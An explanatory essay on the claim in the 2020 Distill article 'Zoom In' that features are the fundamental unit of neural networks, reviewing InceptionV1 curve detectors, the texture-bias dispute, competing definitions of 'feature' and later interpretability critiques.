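# The claim in "Zoom In" (2020) that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks

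## The 2020 essay, its three claims and the network it studied

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "tabby cat", through many simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, so engineers can build a network that classifies images very well and still have little idea how it does so. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such networks work.

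In 2020, most interpretability work sought a simple explanation of what a whole network does. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what researchers would see if they instead studied individual neurons, and even the individual weights connecting them. They imagined people spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron in a network and its connections.

"Zoom In" has six authors, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, who all worked at the AI company OpenAI. Distill, an online machine learning journal, published the essay on March 10, 2020 as the first article in its Circuits thread, a collection of short papers and invited commentary on the insides of neural networks. Olah wrote most of the text and had presented its ideas in a 2019 keynote talk at VISxAI, a visualization workshop. Cammarata helped develop the framing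 and had done much of the detailed study of neurons that the essay drew on.

### The three claims

Olah and his co-authors state their position in three numbered claims:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions."
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network computes a number for, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, often just one neuron. Olah and colleagues also claim that features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood". This is a separate claim, because a network could have basic units that nobody can understand. The third of the essay's three main claims is called universality.

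The three-claim format comes from the history of biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann, an early cell theorist, claimed that the cell is the unit of structure and organization in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Modern biology kept the first two claims, but the third turned out to be, in the words of Olah and colleagues, "horribly wrong". They concluded from this example that it can be valuable to state a strong version of an idea one believes, even if it may prove false. They call their own claims "deliberately speculative".

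Microscopes also changed what biologists studied, and cell biology became a new field rather than a more careful form of zoology. Olah and colleagues hoped for a similar change in interpretability, and thought the three claims, if true, could support a new field within it. Interpretability researchers did not yet agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. The comparison is not evidence about neural networks, since Schwann's record shows only that claims of this kind can turn out to be right or wrong.

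"Zoom In" presents its three claims as both empirical and normative. They describe what neural networks are like, and that description could turn out to be false. They also recommend a way of looking at networks, which is judged by whether it helps people understand them.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total. In symbols, for inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b:

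activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The neuron's output is called its activation, and the rule that replaces negative totals with zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and a constant of zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4, an activation of 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4, or −2, which ReLU replaces with zero. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and one with a negative weight inhibits it.

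Neurons are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer take the pixels as input, and those in each later layer take the activations of the layer before. The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The directions in the first claim are directions in this space. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody assigns a role to any neuron, so researchers have to investigate whether a neuron responds to something a person could name.

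Image networks usually use convolution. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies it with the same weights at every position of the image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, point out that each neuron therefore runs hundreds of times on a single picture, once per overlapping patch. This produces a map of where the neuron responded and how strongly. Engineers call the neuron together with its map a channel, and Olah and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a channel. The connection between two neurons in successive layers is a small grid of weights (25 in a five-by-five convolution) that shows where the lower neuron has to respond to excite or inhibit the upper one.

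### InceptionV1

The essay's main examples come from one image classifier, InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced it as GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), and it set a new record in that year's ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest. It has 22 layers with weights. Most of these are in nine modules, each of which runs convolutions of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. A ReLU follows every convolution.

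Szegedy and colleagues label the modules 3a to 5b, and interpretability researchers put "mixed" in front, so that "mixed4c" is the third module of the fourth group. A number after the name picks out a neuron: 4e:55 is unit 55 of mixed4e. The modules have these sizes:

| Layer | Positions | Neurons in the output |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
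| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

For one photograph, mixed4c produces a vector of 512 activations at each of 196 positions. The network has around 10,000 neurons in all, including those inside the modules and in the plain convolutional layers before them. A team of people could conceivably examine them one at a time. Carter and colleagues found textures and simple patterns in early layers such as mixed3b, recognizable things such as eyes, leaves and water in mixed4c, and something close to the final categories in mixed5b.

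Those categories come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that the contest's training set has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 categories. Dog breeds make up a disproportionate share of the categories. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether algorithms could make fine distinctions, and the contest has since had 120 breeds. A network has to tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog to score well. Olah and colleagues accordingly found many neurons in InceptionV1 for dog heads and other dog-related features, and dogs appear often in their examples.

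### Two ways to look at a neuron

Activations are hard for people to interpret as numbers, so researchers use methods such as feature visualization to turn them back into pictures. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise, calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise a chosen neuron's activation, alter the image slightly, and repeat. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron respond more, so the method can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Without constraints, however, it tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the network but looks like nothing recognizable. Researchers suppress this noise, for instance by blurring the image or shifting and rotating it slightly between steps.

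The other way is to collect dataset examples by running many real images through the network and looking at those that activate the neuron most. These show what the neuron responds to in practice, and including images that activate it more weakly reveals a range that a single optimized picture leaves out. But a photograph contains many things at once, and the neuron may be responding to any of them.

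Unit 143 of mixed4a is an example of the two used together. It seems to respond mostly to fur, although its first visualization had eyes and downward curves, which could have suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The evidence for fur came when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized for several differing images and some had no eyes. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one was a spoon similar in color and texture to dog fur.

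### The dispute over meaningful neurons

Olah and colleagues note that others had already suggested ideas like their first and third claims. Standard accounts of deep learning described a hierarchy in which early layers detect edges, later ones parts, and the last ones whole objects. For the third claim, universality, they cite earlier studies of "convergent learning", in which separately trained networks developed highly correlated neurons. But they found researchers divided over the first claim. Many considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, while many others thought past reports of them were mistaken. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote papers on both sides, a 2015 review of deep learning that described the hierarchy of parts and objects and a 2017 paper that cast doubt on it.

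In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), Jo and Bengio filtered images to change their fine statistics while keeping the objects the same. Accuracy differed by up to 28% between test sets, which they took as evidence that networks learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts.

The best-known sceptical experiment tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and GoogLeNet, the same design as InceptionV1, chose it 31.2% of the time. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with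 Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that uses only patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ignores where in the image they lie. The correct label was still among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. It identified the tench, a fish, largely from human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

These results show that a network can do much of its task using local cues. They are weaker evidence about what its neurons detect, because they measure only the final answer, and a network may well contain shape detectors that have little effect on that answer. Later work has also challenged the texture result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that Geirhos and colleagues gave texture an advantage by spreading it over the background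 as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds examples in which the image-mixing technique failed to separate shape from texture cleanly. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture and 28% when they cut the image into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. So the sceptics were right that networks rely on local cues, but largely wrong that those cues are textures.

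A different worry concerned patterns that humans cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered ordinary images imperceptibly so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, every new label looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images, and it classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

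Feature visualization works only after its users have suppressed high-frequency noise, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that such constraints hide features that matter to the network. Dataset examples do not fully solve this problem, since a viewer cannot see an imperceptible pattern in a real photograph either. But the same experiments also count against the most sceptical reading, because Ilyas and colleagues built a second collection of images that kept mainly the features used by a network resistant to such alterations, and training on it gave good accuracy too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes another group of adversarial images, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data.

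Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether neurons that look meaningful matter more to a network. They scored each neuron by how much more it responded to its top class than to the rest, then held its output at zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. In networks for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, silencing highly selective neurons did no more harm than silencing unselective ones. This is evidence against the idea that a network recognizes cats mainly through a "cat neuron". It does not undermine most of the first claim, because a neuron that detects curves will respond to many classes and score low on this measure even though its meaning is clear. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not examine selectivity for features other than classes.

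Press coverage was blunter than the papers. The Register's *Object-recognition AI* (2019) said in its headline that neural nets "are really just looking at textures", and Quanta Magazine titled its article *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Olah and colleagues often encountered the belief that networks understand nothing beyond texture. They attributed this partly to the lack of a clear way to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector". After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they were persuaded that the typical neuron is understandable, though some respond to several unrelated things. Since sceptics had no reason to take this on trust, Olah and colleagues offered a few closely studied neurons from InceptionV1 as examples to debate.

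## What "feature" and "fundamental unit" mean in the claim

In the glossary of "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues define a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which means any rule that turns an image into a single number. In a neural network, these functions are directions. A feature in this sense need not mean anything to a person. Three other entries bring meaning in:

| Term | Definition | Example |
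|---|---|---|
| Meaningful feature | Genuinely responds to a property of the input that people can put into words | A neuron for curves |
| Pure feature | Responds to a single latent variable | The car neuron in mixed4c |
| Polysemantic feature | Responds to several unrelated latent variables | A neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars |

A latent variable is an underlying factor that differs between images, such as whether the picture contains a car. A meaningful feature may be noisy or imperfect, and a polysemantic feature still counts as a feature.

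To call a feature polysemantic, a researcher has to judge that the things it responds to are unrelated, and the glossary gives no rule for this. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing left or right. Olah and colleagues treat it as a single feature with two cases, but they call the neuron for cats and cars polysemantic. Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, came to doubt such judgements, and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its best-known examples of polysemantic neurons.

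### What the claim adds to the definition

Consider a layer with only two neurons, one for wheels and one for floppy ears, with activations a₁ and a₂. Every direction in this layer has the form

f(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x)

where x is the image. Weights of 1 and 0 give the wheel neuron, and weights of 0 and 1 give the ear neuron. Weights of 1 and 1 give wheels plus ears, and weights of 0.3 and −0.7 give something nobody has a name for. All four are scalar functions of the input, so all four are features. The same holds for a network with random weights that nobody has trained. If "feature" means only this, then "networks are made of features" is close to true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

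Olah and colleagues do claim more than this. Their glossary entry goes on to say that features are typically meaningful and that researchers can study them rigorously. With those additions, the argument for the first claim needs five premises:

1. Directions can describe everything a layer outputs.
2. Some directions respond to a property that people can put into words.
3. This is the typical case.
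4. Careful experiments can establish what a given direction responds to.
5. A description in terms of these directions is more basic than the alternatives.

Premise 1 is simple arithmetic, because each neuron is a direction and together the neurons give the whole activation vector. One good example is enough to establish Premise 2. Olah and colleagues note that researchers broadly agree that edge detectors exist, but many doubt that there are neurons for ears or faces.

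Premise 3 is hard to test because "typical" requires a population to count. A researcher could sample neurons in InceptionV1 and report how many make sense, but even a two-neuron layer has infinitely many directions. A direction chosen at random also mixes every neuron in the layer, so it would probably have no simple description even if each neuron had one. The premise is therefore testable for directions other than neurons only once someone has said how to choose them. Without such a rule, the claim is also too easy to defend, because whenever a neuron makes no sense, a defender can reply that the real feature is some other direction that nobody has found yet.

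Premise 4 is stronger. Olah and colleagues point out that someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited, and such a prediction can fail. They also concede that their tests of curve neurons cannot fully rule out a rare second kind of image that activates them.

Premise 5 does not follow from the other four. Someone could accept that every neuron in InceptionV1 has a clear meaning and still think that weights, or groups of neurons, are more basic.

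*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who by then included Olah, later separated two parts of the claim that the essay had run together. It calls a representation decomposable if people can describe it in terms of features that are understandable independently of one another, and linear if those features correspond to directions. A network could be decomposable without being linear, for instance if it stored understandable quantities in a more complicated format. Elhage and colleagues consider decomposability more important because it lets a person reason about one part of a network without keeping the whole network in mind.

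### Three readings of "fundamental unit"

"Fundamental" in premise 5 could mean that features are what the network computes with, that explanations work best at the level of features, or that assuming features is useful in research. Different evidence counts against each of these meanings.

If features are what the network computes with, changing one should change the later layers in the way its meaning predicts. This reading would be weakened if such predictions failed, or if the working parts of a computation were not single directions. Engels and colleagues found a likely example of the second case in two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. According to their abstract, these models represent the days of the week in a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day four days after Friday. The researchers intervened on the circles and concluded that these were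 the "fundamental unit of computation" in such tasks. A circle takes up two dimensions, so no single scalar function can capture it.

Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes. Olah wrote that the definition in "Toy Models" had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they combine by addition and scaling. Olah now thought the second claim was much more important. A circle can satisfy it because each point on the circle has its own direction, although none of these directions is special. This view keeps most of the original idea but gives up the definition of a feature as a scalar function.

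A broader objection is that directions describe activations, while the weights and the ReLUs do the computing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) raises this objection against sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to find directions. "Zoom In" partly avoids the problem because its second claim includes the weights. But if explaining the computation requires both features and weights, it is unclear why features alone should be called the fundamental unit.

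On the explanatory reading, the best evidence for features is that they make weights understandable. A researcher can't interpret a weight between two unexplained neurons, but a positive weight makes sense once the researcher knows that one neuron detects wheels and the other detects cars. Evidence that another level of description gives better predictions or control would count against this reading.

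The first claim would also be less plausible if no level were best for every purpose, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). They compare neural networks with living things, which biologists study as ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. They think the best way to divide up a network depends on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. They call the opposing assumption the "One True Decomposition". Their argument does not rule out a special level, however. Biologists still regard the cell as the basic unit of life, because every organism consists of cells and smaller parts cannot live on their own. Supporters of the first claim would need a similar reason for singling out features.

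On the most modest reading, the claim is a working assumption. A counterexample or two would not refute it, because a working assumption can be useful without being exactly true. Statisticians, for example, routinely assume a bell curve for data that only roughly follow one. Evidence against the claim would be years of work that explain little, or important mechanisms that researchers miss because they are looking only for features.

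Evidence for the modest reading does not automatically support the stronger ones. Elhage and colleagues distinguish a "useful post-hoc interpretation" of a network from its "ground truth". They could claim ground truth for their own small networks because they generated the training data from a known list of features, but nobody has such a list for InceptionV1.

### Later definitions of "feature"

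Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and found a problem with each. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They object that this treats "cat", "car", "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" alike, although the first two seem to be features in a way that the last two do not. The definition in the 2020 glossary has the same weakness.

Another option is to define features as concepts in the input that humans can understand. This would exclude too much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no scientist yet understands, and Elhage and colleagues want the definition to include such structures.

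"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) works from a definition in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curves count as features because curve neurons appear in vision models above a certain size. "Cat plus car" presumably does not, because a network with enough neurons would represent the two separately. Under this definition, a small network can have a feature without having a neuron for it.

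Elhage and colleagues call this definition "slightly circular", and in a footnote they compare it to the epsilon-delta definitions of calculus. Each feature must get its own neuron at some network size, but no network, however large, has to have a neuron for every feature. The definition works well for curves, which researchers have found in many networks. The footnote acknowledges that it is much less useful for features that researchers have only hypothesized or have seen only in mixtures. It is also hard to prove that something is not a feature, because a larger network might dedicate a neuron to it. What counts as a feature also depends on the training data. A large network trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, is more likely to develop neurons for those breeds than one trained on street scenes.

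The meaning of "feature" also shifted between 2020 and 2022. Williams and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use the word for a component inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input. Philosophers call the component a vehicle and the property its content. The written word "dog", for example, is a vehicle whose content is the animal. The glossary of "Zoom In" defines features as vehicles, while the last two definitions in "Toy Models" define them as contents. The difference matters for superposition, which now usually means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Under the 2020 definition, this would be trivially true of every layer with at least two neurons, because such a layer has infinitely many features. Superposition is a real hypothesis only if features form a limited set of properties.

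Recent papers have not settled on one meaning:

- *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, includes "the fundamental unit of neural network representations is a feature" in its explanation of basic terms. What Olah and colleagues offered as speculation has become part of the vocabulary.
- *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. This makes it true by definition that features are meaningful, and leaves open how much of a network consists of them.
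- *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder. A feature is then part of the researcher's instrument, and someone still has to show that it matches anything in the original network.
- *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things that researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis".

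### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote the most detailed criticism of the idea in a personal blog post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). To avoid the ambiguity, Smith calls a direction an "atom" and keeps "feature" for the concept it may stand for. Smith also separates several assumptions that researchers often make together. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, as Sharkey and colleagues summarize it, is that networks represent some concepts as directions. The strong form is that they represent all concepts this way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each atom stands for one concept that people can understand in isolation. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong form with monosemanticity. If it were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe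 a network.

Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form but that the strong feature hypothesis is probably false. One problem is deciding what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of many breeds. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes separately, using six atoms. A method that keeps adding atoms might end up with nine, one for each combination such as "red circle". The nine atoms would give a more detailed description, but they would hide the fact that the network represents color and shape separately.

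Another problem is that some quantities may have a clear function without representing anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that matters only inside the program. A direction in a network could play a similar role. It would be useful to the network and would be a feature by the glossary's definition, but it would fail the glossary's test for a meaningful feature.

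Smith's most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge it does not store as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move based on a long search through future positions, without any internal quantity that represents the reason. Similarly, saying that a network recognizes Arabic text with an "Arabic feature" doesn't explain how the network computes that feature. Smith suggests that circuits may be more fundamental than features, which may sometimes be only a by-product of circuits.

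These objections do not all apply equally to "Zoom In". AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls on a neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search inside a language model's weights. The example shows that knowledge can be tacit, but not that it is tacit in an image classifier. The point about Arabic is strongest against a bare catalogue of features, whereas Olah and colleagues try to trace each feature back through the weights to earlier ones. They also say only that features are "typically" meaningful, and they describe polysemantic neurons as a major challenge. But they do not qualify the claim that features are the fundamental unit, and a direction that works like a loop counter would be a problem for them too.

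In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", mainly because the hypothesis leads to a regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith found it more defensible to say that directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but remained sceptical of that too. Sharkey and colleagues report that studies have already shown that the strong linear hypothesis is false for some models.

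### Research without an agreed definition

Nearly five years after "Zoom In", "Open Problems" listed the unclear nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. The paper, which has 29 authors from organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, called satisfying formal definitions "elusive" but added that even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

Defenders of the first claim can point to biology, where research also came before definitions. Robert Hooke published the first picture of a cell in the 1660s, about 170 years before Schwann's three claims. Olah and colleagues stress that Hooke's discovery was qualitative and changed science anyway. Similarly, Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, decades before biologists knew that genes consist of DNA. Both "Toy Models" and Olah's 2024 note cite *Proofs and Refutations*, in which the philosopher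 Imre Lakatos shows mathematicians revising the definition of a polyhedron as counterexamples appear. In the note, Olah writes that definitions "can and should change and be fluid in research".

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a definition before the research begins. It does less to show that features are fundamental, because early biologists had other ways to check their work. People looking through a microscope could largely agree on where one plant cell ended and the next began, and geneticists could predict the proportions of traits in a new generation without knowing what a gene was made of. Neurons are equally easy to pick out, so the comparison works fairly well for a curve neuron, but less well for directions in general. As Williams and colleagues point out, researchers who use sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features, at a finer or coarser grain, depending on the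 settings they choose, and have no principled way to decide between the results.

### A hard case: fur or dogs

Olah and colleagues mention two features that would be easy to confuse, a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies. Both would respond to many of the same photographs because ImageNet contains so many dogs. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to almost every picture of a dog, and researchers want to know whether it detects fur texture or dog bodies.

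The definitions do not settle whether a neuron that responds to both fur coats and hairless dogs represents "fur" or "dog". The neuron is a scalar function in either case. People can easily put both concepts into words, and a sufficiently large network might dedicate a neuron to each. The glossary also allows for noise, so someone who favors "dog" can dismiss the response to a fur coat as noise, and someone who favors "fur" can dismiss the response to a hairless dog.

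A causal test can still leave it unclear which concept a part of a model represents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports a definition by Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. A fur detector could meet both conditions for "dog", because it would be active in most dog photographs and silencing it would probably make the network worse at recognizing dogs.

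Part of the difficulty is philosophical. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for "cat-shaped things", and whether this depends on the inputs that activate it or the behavior it leads to. If a neuron responds to any fur but later layers use it only to identify dogs, it detects fur by the first criterion and arguably represents dogs by the second. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of the neuron and still label it differently.

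Researchers can at least test which images activate the neuron by using pictures that show fur without a dog or a dog without fur, such as fur coats and hairless dogs. Geirhos and colleagues used the same approach when they made an image of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The weights also provide evidence. A fur detector needs little more than fine texture from the layers below, whereas a dog detector should also draw on neurons for snouts, eyes and ears, and should respond more when these are in the right places.

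## The evidence that single neurons detect meaningful things

"Zoom In" uses evidence from both images and weights to argue that particular neurons in InceptionV1 detect particular things. Its three examples are curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and a dog head detector.

The curve detectors are in mixed3b, an early layer, and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each one responds most strongly to curves facing a particular way, and together they cover the full range of orientations. They respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in color, or when short lines stick out from it at right angles. A neuron that uses curves to detect a circle or a spiral does not count as a curve detector. Olah and colleagues chose this example because it lies between simple edge detectors and the high-level detectors that many researchers doubt.

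High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This pattern appears along the outline of a sharply focused object in front of a blurred background, so these neurons probably help the network find the boundaries of objects. Olah and colleagues had not expected these neurons and were confused by them at first, which is some evidence that researchers don't just find what they are looking for. However, people can also make up a convincing explanation after the fact.

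The third example is a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Its feature visualization shows a dog head with impossible geometry, and the photographs that activate it also fit this interpretation. Olah and colleagues consider these two pieces of evidence together a strong argument. They suggest further tests with a 3D model of a dog's head, but acknowledge that such tests take a lot of effort for complicated features. The essay therefore gives its most detailed evidence for curve detectors, and much less for neurons like this one, which sceptics doubt most.

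### The seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves, and think the same methods would work for other features. Later in 2020, the same six researchers published a longer article on these neurons. They took most of their measurements from unit 379 of mixed3b.

The first argument comes from feature visualization. Optimizing an image to activate a curve detector reliably produces curves, even when the procedure also rewards variety among the images. This is causal evidence, but only about the strongest possible responses, and a neuron could behave differently at the weaker activation levels that ordinary photographs produce.

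The second argument, from dataset examples, covers those ordinary activation levels. The ImageNet images that activate a curve detector most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or misaligned ones. This evidence is correlational. Many of the top images for unit 379 are clocks, so the images alone can't show whether it detects curves or clocks. To find out, the researchers multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight to unit 379. These products make up the unit's total input, so they show where its activation came from. When the researchers turned the products back into pictures, they saw the curved parts of the clocks and other objects.

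For the third argument, the researchers drew their own curves. This is also causal evidence, because they could change one property at a time. Some drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, and color and brightness made little difference. To check whether any shape with the right orientation would activate a neuron, the researchers also drew sharp angles and gradually rounded them. The response grew stronger as the shapes became rounder. However, drawings cannot cover everything that occurs in photographs. These drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

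The fourth argument, joint tuning, is that the neurons form a family. When the researchers rotate a photograph that activates one curve detector, that detector's activation gradually falls and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rises. Because rotating the image is an intervention, this shows that orientation affects the activations causally. It does not by itself show that the curve is responsible, because everything else in the photograph rotates too. The mixed3b family also covers orientations less evenly than the essay suggests. It has two large gaps, which neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill, and researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that do not appear as individual neurons.

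The last three arguments are based on circuits. In the fifth, Olah and colleagues read a method for detecting curves from the weights that feed into the neurons. The neurons build mainly on simpler curve and line detectors. This goes beyond correlation because the weights cause the activation, but a person still has to interpret them. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that something else also makes the neurons fire, but they say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and small weights can add up.

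The sixth argument is based on how later neurons use the output. Curve detectors feed into neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if they detect curves. This helps determine whether a neuron represents a property or something that merely accompanies it, because a clock detector would be an odd input to a spiral detector. The connections are causal, but tracing them does not measure how the circle neurons would respond if the curve detectors were silenced.

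Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how curve detection works. The replacement neurons behaved much like the originals, but not identically. This is the most demanding of the seven tests, because the replacements would have behaved differently if the explanation had left out something essential. The result is causal evidence that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, though the original neurons might also do something else.

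### The search for a second function

A neuron can respond to curves and also to something unrelated, just as the cat-and-car neuron responds to both cats and cars. The longer article therefore argues separately that curve detectors have no meaningful secondary function. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. The sample included a fixed number of images from each range of activation, so that rare strong responses and common weak ones were both well represented. The four categories were curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different orientation, and images with no curve.

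Cammarata's labels matched the activations well. Strong responses came from curves, and strongly negative pre-ReLU values came from curves in other orientations. The match was less clear for weak responses, many of which came from images labelled as having no curve. The researchers traced these responses to the layer below and found subtle curves in many of the images. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves, which made faint ones hard to judge.

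These weak responses matter because they are common. Unit 379 is active in about 11% of cases, and its activation is usually low. The researchers therefore estimated how much each category contributes to the neuron's average output, which gives more weight to strong responses. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The researchers consider this figure conservative and attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activated the neuron.

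This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on the pictures of subtle curves. The researchers made those pictures from the neurons that feed into unit 379, many of which detect lines and curves, which may be partly why the pictures look curved. Feature visualization produced only curves, and the strong responses were very consistent. These findings are better evidence against a major second function.

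Olah and colleagues conclude that anything other than curves that activates curve detectors must be rare or must activate them more weakly. They believe their evidence meets the standards neuroscientists use for neurons in the brain. Their conclusion about these neurons is reasonable, but the neurons could still respond weakly to something else, and later layers could use that response.

### From a few neurons to the typical one

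Even perfect evidence about curve detectors would not show that most neurons are understandable. InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons, and Olah and colleagues chose their examples because they were illustrative. They base the claim that the typical neuron is understandable on their "thousands of hours" of study. The essay gives no random sample or count that a sceptic could check.

In an early outside study, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to rely less on personal judgement. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* describes how they used a statistical method to look for the main properties that groups of neurons respond to. In each of the first two layers of InceptionV1, one version of the method recovered all seven properties they had hypothesized from the OpenAI team's catalogue of neurons, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and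 red. This agreement is encouraging, but the two layers come before mixed3b and contain only simple features. Dey and colleagues also warn that people still have to interpret the results and are more likely to notice the properties they expect.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) directly tested people's understanding of neurons. Participants saw images that activated an InceptionV1 neuron very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Someone who understood the neuron should score well above the 50% expected from guessing.

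In the first experiment, which had ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92% after seeing real photographs. Without any example images, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and other people. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly selected neurons with ones picked for being easy to interpret, most of which came from the earlier article "Feature Visualization". People did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but not significantly so. With so few participants, this does not rule out a modest difference, but it suggests that the published examples were not rare exceptions.

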